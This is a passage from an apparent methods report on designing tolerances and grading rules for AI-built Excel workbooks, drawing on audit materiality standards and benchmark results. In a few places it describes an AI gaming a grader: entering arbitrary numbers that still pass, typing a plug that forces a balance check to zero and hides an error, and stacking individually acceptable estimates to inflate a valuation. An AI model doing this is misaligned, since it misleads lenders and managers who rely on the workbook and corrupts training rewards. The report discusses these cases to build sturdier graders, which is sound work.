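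A check finds most of these cases. After calculating a tolerance, the program sets the cell's value to each end of the accepted range in turn and recalculates the spreadsheet. If the output changes by more than the cell's share of the threshold at either end, the program halves the tolerance and repeats the check.

A cell's influence is harder to measure when the model has circular references. In many loan models, interest depends on the year-end debt, which depends on the cash left after paying interest. Suppose the interest rate is 7% and the company pays 25% tax on its income. An extra dollar of interest adds 75 cents to the debt, which adds another 5.25 cents of interest, and so on until the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.0525) = 1.055 dollars. A program that goes through the formulas only once gets 1.00. When a user switches on repeated calculation, Excel by default stops after 100 rounds,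 or earlier if no result changes by more than 0.001. If the test change to a cell is very small, it could move the output by about as much as the error that remains when Excel stops, so the designer should use a larger change or a stricter stopping rule.

When a cell feeds several key outputs, the designer has to calculate a tolerance for each output and keep the smallest. For example, EBITDA excludes depreciation, so the slope is zero, and dividing by zero would give depreciation an unlimited tolerance. But the manager cares about pre-tax income, for which the slope is 1 and the limit of 3.0 applies. If a cell affects no key output, the designer needs a fallback, such as a fixed percentage, so that an AI can't put any number there and still pass.

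### Which rule to use

The flat rule is easy to explain, and it is reasonable when all the cells hold values of similar size in the same unit and the grader checks their total separately. A uniform percentage works in any unit and needs no calculation, which is probably why it is popular, but it isn't tied to the decision the workbook supports.

Proportional shares are the best of the size-based rules for most spreadsheets. Only they keep the total error within T when errors have a common cause, and adding a minimum tolerance for rounding can keep them from failing correct work in a short list of costs.

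In a very large workbook, a guarantee of that kind makes the tolerances too tight. If 594 equal cells fed EBITDA, each would get a tolerance of 2.0/594 = 0.003, far less than the 0.05 error that rounding can cause. Under the square-root rule each would get 2.0/√594 = 0.08, which is enough to allow for rounding. The square-root rule suits a long list of inputs that the AI estimates or reads from documents one by one, as long as the grader also checks the total.

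How the expert rounded the reference values also matters, and it supports equal or percentage tolerances rather than square-root ones. If the expert rounded every cost to the nearest $0.1 million, rounding alone could explain a difference of up to $0.05 million in each, which suggests equal tolerances. If the expert instead kept three significant figures, a cost of $200 million could be off by up to $0.5 million and one of $4.00 million by only $0.005 million, which suggests percentage tolerances.

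Influence is the right starting point for rates, ratios and anything else that can't be added up in dollars. It works best if the designer first gives each input a tolerance large enough to cover rounding and then divides the rest of the threshold. For the buyer, whose limit on the terminal value is 8.6, three equal shares of the limit give each rate a tolerance of 0.047 percentage points. That is slightly too strict if the expert rounded the rates to 0.1 points, because rounding alone can cause a difference of 0.05 points.

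Allowing for rounding first uses 3.1 of the buyer's limit for each rate and 0.7 for the cash flow, or about 6.8 in all. Splitting the remaining 1.7 equally among the three inputs brings the tolerances to 0.059 points for each rate and 0.09 for the cash flow. If all three inputs are off by their full tolerance in the direction that lowers the terminal value, that value is 420.1, just above the buyer's price of 420.

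## Setting tighter limits for cells by their role

Suppose a designer gives the small company's EBITDA a working threshold of 1.5, which is 75% of the overall materiality of 2.0. The AI reports EBITDA of 78.7 instead of 80, and the cell passes because the error is only 1.3. But the workbook then divides net debt of 276 by 78.7 and gets a debt ratio of 3.507, which is above the loan's limit of 3.50, so it shows the lender a breach that doesn't exist.

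The false breach appears once EBITDA is understated by more than 1.14, the lender's limit from earlier. An error of 1.2 therefore reverses this lender's decision, while an error of 1.1, almost the same size, doesn't change it. Because the limit comes from the loan agreement, the designer can't calculate it from the size of the cell's value and has to know the cell's role, meaning what the workbook uses it for.

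Auditing offers two sources for such limits: specific materiality, which is the lower threshold for a sensitive account, and a 1999 SEC staff bulletin on why small errors can matter.

### Specific materiality in use

Using the lender's 1.14 as a specific limit for EBITDA also tightens the tolerances of the cells that feed it. With proportional shares, the tolerance for the largest cost line falls from 1.25 to 0.71. Depreciation doesn't feed EBITDA, so its tolerance stays the same.

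Auditors can also set a lower limit because of an item's nature. The PCAOB gives the example of a company's dealings with related parties, such as its directors, where a conflict of interest could make a small misstatement important to investors.

The PCAOB also accepts that it is ordinarily impractical to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature. An auditor who samples payments can choose a sample large enough to find big errors, but no reasonable sample would reliably include one small payment to a director's relative. A grader compares every target cell anyway, so applying a strict rule to a small number takes no extra work. But the grader needs the rule in advance, while an auditor can find an error first and then consider its significance.

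### The SEC's bulletin on small errors

In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC staff say that relying exclusively on a percentage threshold to judge materiality "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." They give the example of a hypothetical company whose errors overstate net income by 4%. Management and the auditor decide that the errors are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff reject this reasoning. They accept a 5% threshold as "an initial step" that supports a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but they still require an analysis of all the relevant circumstances.

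The bulletin lists nine considerations that may make a small error material:

- whether the item can be measured precisely or has to be estimated, and how imprecise the estimate is
- whether the error masks a change in earnings or another trend
- whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- whether it turns a loss into a profit or the reverse
- whether it concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role in operations or profits
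- whether it affects compliance with regulations
- whether it affects compliance with loan covenants (the conditions in a loan agreement) or other contracts
- whether it increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus
- whether it conceals an unlawful transaction.

The list is not exhaustive. One footnote describes a case close to the debt ratio example, in which a correction to inventory is too small to matter to income but puts the company in default on its loan. In another, the SEC staff limit the bulletin to evaluating errors already identified, so a designer who turns its considerations into rules for unseen work is using them for a purpose the staff did not address.

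### Legal standing and criticism

The bulletin describes how the SEC's staff interpret the law. It is not a Commission rule, and the Commission did not formally approve it. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletins* still lists it and does not mark it as rescinded, though it marks a later bulletin on crypto-assets that way.

The bulletin's standing in court comes largely from *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities*, a 2000 decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Shareholders alleged that Citizens, a communications and public services company, had reported fees earned in 1995 as income for 1996. A lower court dismissed the case because the disputed fees were only 1.7% of the year's revenue. The appeals court instead compared the $6.9 million recorded in the first quarter with that quarter's after-tax income and found that it came to 17.7%. It held that amounts of this size could not be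 dismissed as immaterial so early in the case. The judges said the bulletin lacked the force of law but found it "persuasive guidance."

The Second Circuit also quoted a Supreme Court warning that a test based on a single fact must be "over-inclusive or underinclusive." In grading, the equivalent faults are false failures and false passes.

Later rulings by the same court were less uniform. The court overturned a dismissal in a 2011 case against Blackstone but examined arguments based on the bulletin more critically in a case against Royal Bank of Scotland, according to *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds*, a commentary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

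Critics thought the bulletin went too far. *A Broader View Of Materiality* (Mondaq, 1999), a law firm's newsletter, argued that rejecting every numerical test made the meaning of materiality less clear. It forecast longer, more expensive audits and objected that managers and auditors would have to predict how the market might react to an error. Another legal summary on Mondaq warned that auditors might start reporting routine disagreements to the audit committee to protect themselves. *Clarifying and protecting materiality standards in financial statements* (Fang and Jacobs, 2000) described the bulletin as ending a long-standing practice of relying on numbers alone.

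When the bulletin came out, the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, said in an SEC press release that it "does not break any new ground." The text partly supports him, since it relies on a 1976 Supreme Court ruling and a 1980 statement by FASB, the body that sets US accounting standards. FASB had already refused to set general numerical standards. Even so, the lawyers may have been right that practice would have to change, because a reminder of an old rule can force changes on people who have stopped following it.

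The SEC's guidance on materiality has continued to receive support. The SEC Advisory Committee on Improvements to Financial Reporting's *Audit Process and Compliance Subcommittee Update* (2008) quotes a subcommittee that found the guidance appropriate for its purpose. *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024) describes a 2024 meeting where John White, a former SEC director, said he had asked many people whether any factors were missing or outdated and had heard of none. Turner also spoke in favor of the guidance, though he had a stake in the answer as its architect.

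At the same meeting, the accounting researcher Preeti Choudhary presented figures on 2,500 audits. In 41% of the audits, companies corrected none of the errors their auditors found, and in 10% they corrected all of them. In fewer than 1%, they left errors larger than materiality, and 12% of those companies later restated their accounts. According to Ho, Choudhary thinks managers might be misapplying the guidance or using its flexibility to excuse large errors, but her study did not examine which. A designer can reduce the risk of using flexibility to excuse large errors by writing the rules before seeing any AI results.

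The critics' complaint about clarity has more force in grading than in auditing, because a program can't weigh "all relevant circumstances" and needs the kind of fixed rules that the bulletin discourages. Auditors often start with such rules too. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a full qualitative analysis is so complex that almost everyone uses numerical estimates to find potential problems. A designer can follow the bulletin more closely by having someone who knows the task choose the rule for each cell, so that the program only has to apply it.

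### Rules for limits and signs

Four of the bulletin's considerations involve comparing a number with a limit: analysts' expectations, regulations, loan covenants and bonuses. In a workbook, the limit might be a sales target, a bank's minimum capital ratio, or the price a buyer has to pay.

Write L for the limit. If the contract allows a ratio of exactly L, the cell passes when two conditions hold:

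- |x − r| ≤ t, where t is the size-based tolerance
- x and r are both at or below L, or both above it.

The second condition alone would be far too loose because it would accept a debt ratio of 1.0. An EBITDA error of 1.5 can move the ratio by about 0.066, so a tolerance of t = 0.066 would accept ratios from 3.384 to 3.516. The second condition lowers the top of that range to 3.50.

The rule also catches errors that hide a real breach. Suppose the correct EBITDA is 78, which gives a ratio of 3.54. If the AI reports 79, an error of only 1.0, the ratio is 3.49 and the company appears to comply.

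The grader should apply the rule to the ratio itself as well as to EBITDA. Net debt could rise by 4 before the ratio reached 3.50, so overstating it by 2 is harmless alone. Understating EBITDA by 0.6 is also harmless alone. Together, the two errors give a ratio of 278/79.4 = 3.501, just over the limit.

Rounding can move this ratio by up to 0.011, so the rule doesn't work when the reference value is between 3.489 and 3.511, and an expert still needs to review such a cell. The program should also compare unrounded numbers, since Excel displays 3.504 as 3.50 when set to two decimals.

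A change from loss to profit works the same way, with zero as the limit. Suppose the small company closes a factory at a one-off cost of 39.5, which leaves pre-tax income of 0.5. If the AI reports −0.5, the error of 1.0 is within the working threshold, but the manager sees a loss instead of a profit. A check that the signs match would fail this cell. Rounding can move pre-tax income by 0.35, so the check isn't reliable when the reference value is less than 0.35 from zero.

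### Rules for trends and important parts of the business

To apply the factor about trends, the grader must compare changes between periods as well as values. Suppose last year's pre-tax income was 39.5, so the reference value of 40 is a small rise. An AI that reports 39.2 is wrong by only 0.8, but the error turns the rise into a fall. The grader can require the change to have the right sign when the correct change is larger than the noise floor. Here the correct change is 0.5 and the noise floor is 0.35, so the check is just barely usable.

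The period in which income is recorded also matters, for the reason the court gave in the Citizens case. If the small company earns 10 in each quarter, an AI that moves 1.5 of income from the fourth quarter to the first still gets the annual total right. But the first quarter is 15% too high, which would mislead someone checking whether the business can pay its bills each quarter. If the model's user reads quarterly results, each quarter needs its own tolerance.

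The factor about important parts of the business calls for a separate limit on any line that the task singles out. Suppose 10 of the company's revenue of 400 comes from a new product, and the buyer mainly cares about that product. An error of 1.5 is under 0.4% of total revenue but 15% of the product's sales. A threshold of 2.0 is 0.5% of total revenue, and the same percentage of the product's sales gives a tolerance of 0.05. Rounding to one decimal can cause an error that large, so the limit can't be tighter unless the inputs are more precise.

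The closest spreadsheet equivalent to concealing an unlawful transaction may be a typed adjustment that forces a balance check to zero and hides a mistake elsewhere. The check shows the correct value, so no tolerance would reveal the adjustment, and the grader has to inspect the formula. The bulletin's warnings about deliberate small misstatements matter more when the grade is a training reward.

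### Rules for exact inputs and estimates

The considerations so far justify stricter limits, but the one about precision can also justify looser ones. The SEC staff quote FASB's observation that a larger deviation may be acceptable when less precision is attainable. A company can usually estimate what it owes its suppliers more accurately than what a lawsuit will cost, so a deviation that is material in the supplier balance might be trivial in the lawsuit estimate.

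An AI can copy a growth rate exactly when the task supplies it, but not when it has to forecast the rate. If the task supplies 2%, the earlier influence-based tolerance of 0.35 percentage points would still accept 2.3%, even though no correct reading of the task gives that rate. The terminal value would then be 30/(0.09 − 0.023) = 447.8, which is 4.5% too high.

A grader might fail a copying error even when it is too small to change anyone's decision, and the bulletin's section on record-keeping helps explain why. US law requires listed companies to keep reasonably accurate books, and this requirement can cover even immaterial errors. In judging what is reasonable, the SEC staff consider how much an error would cost to correct and whether the accounting rules leave room for disagreement. Copying 2% correctly takes no extra effort, and nobody could reasonably dispute the number. The same considerations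 favor leniency where the instructions are unclear.

Requiring exact inputs also catches mistakes that an estimate would otherwise offset. Suppose the task states a discount rate of 9% but leaves the growth rate to the AI. The AI enters 9.3% and chooses growth of 2.3%, which is within the range that experts would accept. The gap between the rates is still 7 percentage points, so the terminal value is still 428.6, and a grader that checks only the result would pass it. Under the exact-match rule, the discount rate fails. The bulletin calls for particular care when an error in an estimate offsets one in an item that can be measured precisely.

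Crossing no limit and changing no trend should not excuse a large error. In 2008 the SEC's advisory committee considered letting some large errors count as immaterial, and Compliance Week reported objections, mostly from investor groups. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned in *Assessing Materiality* that simply applying the factors in reverse to excuse large errors might be inappropriate. He also argued that the larger an error is, the harder it is for qualitative factors to outweigh its size. His statement has no legal force either, but it supports applying the role rules on top of the size-based tolerance. A wider tolerance is justified only when more than one answer is correct.

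### A table of roles

The table combines these rules with the size-based tolerances. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Role | Example in the small company | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Input stated in the task | Growth rate of 2% | Exact match |
| Identity, a result that must hold in any correct workbook | Assets less liabilities and equity, which should be 0 | Zero, give or take the noise floor |
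| Sign, date, count or switch | The forecast year; scenario 1 or 2 | Exact match |
| Ratio tested against a limit | Debt ratio of 3.45, with a limit of 3.50 | The right side of the limit, and within the size-based tolerance |
| Calculated amount | EBITDA of 80 | Within 1.5, or 1.14 for understatements because of the loan |
| Forecast that rests on the AI's own assumptions | Growth rate, if the task leaves it open | A range fixed in advance, or a check of the reasoning |

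"Exact" here means equal after converting units, apart from tiny differences that come from storing decimals. The earlier exception for signs still applies, so a cost entered as a negative number can pass if the workbook adds it and the total is right.

Some cells, such as dates, need an exact match. Excel stores dates as day counts, with 20 July 2027 stored as 46,588, so a tolerance of 0.5% would accept any date within about 233 days of it. Valuing a company 201 days too early would pass, even if the grader checked the date cell directly.

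The tolerance for an identity should not depend on the size of the items in it. A tolerance of 1% of total assets would let the small company's balance sheet be out by 6. If the task supplies ten balance sheet items rounded to 0.1, rounding can cause a difference of at most 0.5, and if the figures are unrounded, the difference should be almost zero. Even a small imbalance can result from two large errors that mostly cancel. If assets are overstated by 5.0 and liabilities by 4.7, the difference is only 0.3.

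One cell can have several roles. Pre-tax income is a calculated amount whose sign also matters, and the debt ratio is both calculated and tested against a limit. A cell has to pass every rule that applies to it.

### When the AI chooses the assumption

Suppose the task asks the AI to choose the growth rate, and experts agree in advance that anything from 1.5% to 2.5% is defensible. Correct terminal values then range from 30/0.075 = 400 to 30/0.065 = 461.5. A narrow tolerance around 428.6 would fail most of these values, while a tolerance wide enough to accept them all would also pass many calculation errors.

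The grader can first check that the AI's growth rate is in the accepted range. It can then put that rate into the reference workbook, recalculate, and compare the results using a narrow tolerance. If the AI chose 2.4%, the recalculated reference is 30/0.066 = 454.5. An answer of 428.6 fails because it doesn't follow from the AI's own assumption.

This method doesn't show whether the AI had a good reason for its choice. At the buyer's price of $420 million, the purchase makes sense only if growth is at least about 1.86%, which is inside the accepted range. Two defensible workbooks could therefore lead to opposite decisions. In that case, the task should ask the AI to justify the growth rate and show how it affects the valuation. An expert or a model judge then has to assess the explanation. A judge can make mistakes, so this role should cover as few cells as possible.

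### Who assigns the roles

FASB argued that materiality judgments belong to people "who have all the facts." For a workbook, that is someone who knows both the task and the model user's decision, usually the expert who built the reference. Labeling 594 cells by hand would be slow, but a program can propose most of the labels:

- A typed number that also appears in the task text is probably a stated input.
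- A formula that subtracts one total from another and gives 0 is probably an identity.
- A cell that selects which branch of other formulas applies is probably a switch.
- A cell that another formula compares with a fixed number is probably tested against a limit. Words such as "covenant" or "must not exceed" in the task are another clue.
- Any remaining formula is a calculated amount.
- A typed number that appears nowhere in the task or its documents is probably an assumption.

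The expert then has to correct these suggestions. Depreciation and interest are both 20 in the small company, so if the task supplies only depreciation, a program that matches numbers without reading their labels would also mark interest as a stated input. It would also miss a loan limit that appears only in an attached contract. Often only a few cells matter most, so the expert should check every proposed exact match and every limit, and can sample the rest.

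A second expert should label the same workbook independently. Suppose the two experts label 100 cells as needing either an exact match or a size-based tolerance. Both mark 20 cells as exact and 60 as size-based, and each marks another 10 as exact that the other does not. They agree on 80% of cells, but since each marks 30% as exact, random labeling at those rates would produce agreement on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, about halfway between chance and full agreement.

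That number doesn't show whether the disagreements matter. To find out, the designer can grade the same AI workbooks twice, once with each expert's labels, and see which results change. If almost none do, either expert's labels will work, but if many do, the score depends on who did the labeling.

The type of disagreement between experts often suggests a remedy. If one expert calls a rate a stated input and the other calls it an assumption, the instructions are probably ambiguous and the designer should rewrite them. If they disagree about whether a limit matters, they may have different model users in mind, so the task should name one. If they still disagree about a cell, the designer can use the looser rule or leave the cell out of the score.

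### What exact matching costs

Requiring exact matches for a role reintroduces some false failures. If 60 of the 594 target cells need an exact match, and the grader wrongly fails one correct cell in a thousand, about 6% of correct workbooks will fail at least one of these checks (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). If it wrongly fails one in 200, the share rises to 26%. Both figures assume the grader's mistakes are independent.

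Most of these failures will probably come from differences in convention. One workbook may store a switch as 1 and another as TRUE. An analyst may date a year's cash flow 31 December or 1 January, or count the days in a loan with or without the first day. A numeric tolerance is a poor remedy, because a one-day tolerance for the loan would also accept an answer that is wrong by a day. The designer can instead list the equivalents that count as correct, or state the convention in the task.

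Some strict checks aren't worth making. If the number of days affects only an interest charge, and one extra day changes that charge by less than its tolerance, the grader can check the charge and ignore the day count. But if the day count determines whether a payment is late under the loan agreement, it needs an exact match, and the task has to specify how to count the days.

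## Adding up cell errors into a grade for the workbook

Tolerances determine which cells pass, but a benchmark usually needs one result for the whole workbook. A workbook with 590 of its 594 target cells right may be safe for a lender to use, or it may be unsafe because one of the four wrong cells is the debt ratio. Auditors also have to reach one opinion from a list of errors, and auditing standards describe how to do it.

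### What auditors do with the errors they find

Auditors record every error that isn't clearly trivial, report it to management, and must then evaluate any that management leaves uncorrected. Under both the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), which is the British version of ISA 450, and the PCAOB's AS 2810, auditors consider these errors individually and together, in relation to the accounts they affect and the financial statements as a whole. If management refuses to correct an error, the FRC also requires the auditor to find out why.

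A grader normally gives the AI no chance to correct its errors, so every error it finds is uncorrected. It could send back a list of failures and grade a second version, but that would measure how well the AI repairs a workbook when told where to look. A grader also has little use for a "clearly trivial" threshold, because recording a small difference takes no extra work. It only needs to leave out differences within the noise floor, which aren't errors.

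Estimates need a different measure of error. When an estimate falls outside the reasonable range, the PCAOB has auditors count only its distance from the nearest reasonable estimate. Suppose experts accept growth rates from 1.5% to 2.5% and the AI uses 2.8%, which gives a terminal value of 30/(0.09 − 0.028) = 483.9. The nearest acceptable value is 461.5, at 2.5% growth, so the error is 22.4 rather than the full 55.3 difference from the reference value of 428.6.

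Estimates that are each acceptable can add up to a misleading result. Under AS 2810, auditors should consider whether management is biased when its estimates are each reasonable but all push earnings the same way. If the experts also accept discount rates from 8.5% to 9.5%, an AI could combine the lowest discount rate with the highest growth rate and get a terminal value of 30/0.06 = 500, which is 17% above the reference even though every input passes. The designer can prevent this by having the experts agree on a range for the terminal value as well as for each rate.

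### When errors cancel

Errors can cancel and leave EBITDA exactly right, as when revenue of 416 offset costs that were 5% too high. But revenue was still wrong by 16, eight times overall materiality. The FRC uses a similar example to explain why other errors are unlikely to offset a material one, since the statements remain materially wrong even if earnings are exactly right. The SEC's 1999 bulletin on small errors gives the same warning, according to FindLaw's legal summary, *SEC Issues Staff Accounting Bullentin On “Materiality” In Preparing Financial Statements*.

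Auditors have more freedom to offset small errors within the same account. If one bill in a cost line is 0.5 too high and another is 0.4 too low, the auditor may be able to treat them as a single error of 0.1. The auditor must first consider whether the account might contain other undetected errors.

### Errors carried over from earlier years

An error that management leaves uncorrected can affect the next year's accounts too. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes two ways of measuring such an error. In its example, a company records $20 too much expense every year for five years, so a liability on its balance sheet ends up $100 too high.

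- The *rollover* method counts only the error that arose in this year's income, which is $20.
- The *iron curtain* method counts the whole error in the year-end balance sheet, which is $100.

Under the rollover method, a large false balance can build up in small steps, and some companies had argued that it should then stay on the books forever. The iron curtain method can miss an error in this year's expense when the closing balance is right. Suppose the company removes the $80 left over from the first four years and makes no new error. The closing balance is then right, but this year's expense is $80 too low because it includes the correction of earlier years.

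The rollover figure can also be the larger one. In the bulletin's other example, a company recorded $110 of this year's revenue last year and $50 of next year's revenue this year. This year's revenue is therefore $60 too low, and the amount customers owe at year-end is $50 too high.

The SEC staff want companies to measure errors both ways and adjust the accounts if either result is material. The FRC accepts different approaches, though it notes that using the same one each year gives consistency.

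A forecast that covers several years needs both measures for the same reason. Suppose the AI leaves a cost of 0.4 out of every year of the small company's five-year workbook. A grader that checks only yearly results can miss this because each year's EBITDA is only 0.4 too high, but net debt is 2.0 too low by the end, ignoring tax and interest. If the AI instead enters the right cost in year five and adds the missing 1.6 from earlier years, that year's EBITDA is 1.6 too low, which is more than the working threshold of 1.5. A grader that checks only closing balances can miss this mistake because closing debt is correct.

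### Four grades for the same workbook

Now suppose the AI enters 201.2 for the cost line of 200 and 98.9 for the cost line of 100. The first is 1.2 too high and the second is 1.1 too low, so EBITDA is 79.9, only 0.1 below the reference value.

The grader checks ten cells: the four cost lines, EBITDA, pre-tax income, tax, net income, the debt ratio and the terminal value. Dividing the EBITDA threshold of 2.0 in proportion to size gives these two cost lines tolerances of 1.25 and 0.625, so the first passes and the second fails. The other eight cells pass.

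In a second example, the workbook has every cost right, but a faulty formula gives a debt ratio of 3.52 instead of 3.45. Nine of its ten cells are again correct. In the weighted grade, the debt ratio counts for 40%, EBITDA for 20% and each of the other eight cells for 5%.

| Grade | Two cost errors that nearly cancel | Debt ratio of 3.52 |
|---|---|---|
| All cells must pass | Fail | Fail |
| Share of cells passed | 90% | 90% |
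| Share weighted by importance | 95% | 60% |
| Error in key outputs against their thresholds | Pass | Fail |

The first rule, which SpreadsheetBench 2 uses, can't distinguish between these two workbooks, and its result also depends on how the designer divided the threshold. With square-root tolerances of 1.58 and 1.12, both cost lines pass, and so does the workbook.

The share of cells passed can't distinguish the two workbooks either, although only the second shows the lender a false breach. Vals AI scores its template mode this way and its scratch mode by the share of rubric checks passed. It warns that high scores mean "substantial but incomplete work," so it doesn't treat 90% as a sign that a client could use the workbook.

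Weights help, but the second workbook still earns 60% with the lender's most important number, the debt ratio, wrong. If the designer turns the score into a pass or fail, the pass mark determines whether that error alone fails the workbook. With a pass mark of 80%, a wrong cell can fail the workbook by itself only if its weight is above 20%. The debt ratio's weight of 40% is therefore enough to fail the workbook at that pass mark, but not at a pass mark of 50%.

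The fourth grade compares only the results that the model user relies on, and it is the only one of the four that gives an outright pass to the workbook with two cost errors. Model ML's test of AI-built Excel workbooks seems to take a similar approach, since its headline measure in results published by OpenAI is "Key outputs correct."

### Whether the workbook should pass

The two cost errors are real mistakes. Rounding could move each line by at most 0.05, and these errors are more than 20 times as large. The 0.1 difference in EBITDA is within that cell's noise floor of 0.25, so a grader that checked only EBITDA would miss both errors.

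For the lender, the debt ratio is 276/79.9 = 3.454, which is almost exactly right. But if someone later corrects the second cost to 100, EBITDA falls to 78.8 and the ratio rises to 3.503, so the workbook shows a breach that doesn't exist. The first error exceeds the lender's limit of 1.14 by itself, and the original ratio looks right only because another error offsets it. An auditor who had set 1.14 as a specific limit would probably not accept the offset, and a grader shouldn't either.

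The manager's case is different because the cut-off for freezing hiring is pre-tax income of 37. Pre-tax income is 39.9 with both errors, 38.8 with only the second corrected, and 41.1 with only the first corrected. The manager makes the same choice each time, so the workbook should pass for the hiring decision.

A grader can apply this reasoning by adding to the fourth grade the condition that no error may by itself move a key output past its limit. The workbook then fails for the lender and passes for the manager. The condition also catches the revenue of 416, because that error alone moves EBITDA by 16.

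A stricter option is to limit the sum of the errors' absolute values, so that none cancel. Here the total is 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3, which is above 2.0, so the workbook would fail for everyone. This might suit a workbook that many people will reuse, but in a large one harmless differences would use up the limit. If 594 cost cells each differed by 0.05 because of rounding, the total would be almost 30. The grader would have to leave out differences within the noise floor before adding the rest.

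### One mistake and many wrong cells

Most cells in a financial workbook depend on others, so one mistake can spread. Suppose the AI enters 204 instead of 200 on the cost line and does everything else correctly.

| Cell | Reference value | AI's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cost line | 200 | 204 | Fail |
| Other three cost lines | 100, 16 and 4 | 100, 16 and 4 | Pass |
| EBITDA | 80 | 76 | Fail |
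| Pre-tax income | 40 | 36 | Fail |
| Tax | 10 | 9 | Fail |
| Net income | 30 | 27 | Fail |
| Net debt/EBITDA | 3.45 | 3.63 | Fail |
| Terminal value | 428.6 | 385.7 | Fail |

The terminal value assumes that the mistake carries over into next year's cash flow. One typing mistake makes seven of the ten cells fail, so the workbook scores 30%. The workbook with a faulty debt ratio scored 90%, although both workbooks would mislead the lender about the loan.

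Counting failed cells therefore measures how many other cells depend on the mistake. It also makes the score depend on the layout. If the expert had split the year into twelve months and the AI repeated the same mistake in each, about twelve times as many cells would be wrong. An auditor would record one misstatement of 4.0 and then work out its effects on the rest of the accounts.

### Evidence from Vals AI

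The scores from version 1.0 of Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark suggest that errors that spread from cell to cell have a large effect. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 89% of the formula checks in scratch mode but only 64% of the numerical ones. A formula check tests whether a cell refers to the right inputs. Vals AI explains that a formula can pass this check and still give the wrong number because one of its inputs is wrong.

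As a rough calculation, if each number depended on a chain of just four formulas, and each formula was independently right 89% of the time, 0.89⁴ ≈ 63% of the numbers would be right. Real chains are often much longer, so the mistakes are probably not independent, and some formula errors may not change the result.

Nearly all the AI models did worst on leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer acquires a company mostly with borrowed money, and on discounted cash flow valuations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both, compared with 87% on tasks that mainly summarize data. Vals AI attributes the low scores to the long chain of linked calculations in these tasks, where an early error affects everything after it.

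This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. Buyout models may be harder to build, though the same AI model scored 81% on mergers, which also involve many linked calculations. Numerical checks can also fail because of rounding or units, and the language model that applied the rubric may have graded formulas more leniently than numbers. A better test would be to correct only the first mistake in each workbook, recalculate, and count how many of the wrong numbers became right.

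The gap also disappears for some of the weakest models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning passed 13% of numerical checks and 12% of formula checks, so most of its formulas were evidently wrong. Counting wrong numbers is more misleading for a strong model, because its few mistakes make the results of correct formulas wrong too.

In Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), the best score on version 1.1 appears to be about 77%, close to Claude Fable 5.1's overall score on the older version.

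### Recalculating from the AI's own numbers

A grader can avoid punishing one mistake repeatedly by checking each cell against the AI's own earlier numbers. School examiners do something similar when they give marks for correct working after an early slip. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the cells so that each one comes after the cells it depends on.
2. Compare the typed inputs with their reference values as usual.
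3. For every calculated cell, put the AI's values for its direct inputs into the reference formula and recalculate.
4. Compare the AI's result with the recalculated one, using a narrow tolerance. If they differ, a new mistake starts in that cell.

In the workbook with a cost of 204, the cost line fails the comparison in step 2. The reference formula for EBITDA then gives 400 − 204 − 100 − 16 − 4 = 76, which matches the AI's answer. The remaining cells also match, so the score rises from 30% to 90%. If the AI had also used a tax rate of 20%, its tax would be 7.2 instead of the recalculated 9, and the grader would correctly count a second mistake.

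The method also catches a typed EBITDA of 80 when the workbook's own costs give 76, which a direct comparison would pass.

It is harder to use when the AI designs its own layout, because the grader has to work out which of the AI's cells correspond to those in the reference. Circular references also make it harder to use, because there is no order in which to check the cells in the loop. The designer can treat the whole loop as one cell and compare only its results.

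The main problem is that the method can pass figures that mislead the workbook's users. The AI's debt ratio of 3.63 passes because it follows from a cost of 204, but it still shows the lender a false breach.

An early mistake can also make the later work too easy. If the AI leaves out the debt, a ratio of 0 follows correctly from net debt of 0, and the cell passes without showing that the AI can calculate debt. Carrying on after an obvious mistake is also a mistake. If the AI types 2,000 instead of 200, EBITDA is −1,720. An analyst would notice that something was wrong, but the recalculated score would still be 90%.

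Tracelight (2026), a company that sells a spreadsheet AI, avoids inherited errors in another way, by comparing each formula with the one in the reference workbook and ignoring the resulting number. A correct number typed in place of a formula therefore scores zero. The test has 240 tasks based on 80 real Excel models, and tasks at the hardest level have an average of 4,200 cells to fill in. Tracelight reports scores of 75% for its own product and 68% for GPT-5.5, though a company's test of its own product is weak evidence of which is better.

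Comparing formulas stops a wrong input from failing every cell that depends on it, but, like recalculation, it can miss that a workbook full of correct formulas gives the lender the wrong ratio. It can also fail correct work unless the grader recognizes equivalent formulas, such as adding four costs one by one instead of using Excel's SUM function.

### Keeping two results

A designer can report two results for each workbook. The first is a pass or fail for the model user, based on comparing the key outputs with their original reference values and applying the condition on single errors. The second is the share of cells that pass after recalculation, which gives partial credit for work whose only errors were inherited.

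The workbook with a cost of 204 fails for the lender but gets 90% partial credit. A developer can see from the partial credit that the AI made one mistake, while the lender can see from the failing grade that the workbook isn't safe to use. Averaging the two results would hide that difference. A leaderboard that needs a single order can rank AI systems by how many of their workbooks pass and use partial credit only to break ties.

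## Testing tolerances on correct and faulty workbooks

An experiment is needed to show whether materiality-based tolerances beat a uniform percentage in practice, because arithmetic on one invented company can't. No published experiment appears to compare the two on spreadsheets. The designer of one would have to collect workbooks that experts accept, plant errors in copies of them, ask people who use such spreadsheets which errors would change their decision, and count how often each rule grades a workbook incorrectly.

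Four versions of the small company's workbook illustrate what the test counts. The model user is the lender, and under every rule a workbook fails if any checked cell fails. The materiality-based rule divides the lender's limit of 1.14 on EBITDA among the cost lines in proportion to their size, with a minimum of 0.05 to allow for rounding. It also requires the debt ratio to be on the correct side of 3.50.

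| Version | Debt ratio | Effect on the lender | Exact | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | Materiality-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cost unrounded, 4.03 instead of 4.0 | 3.451 | None, the work is correct | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
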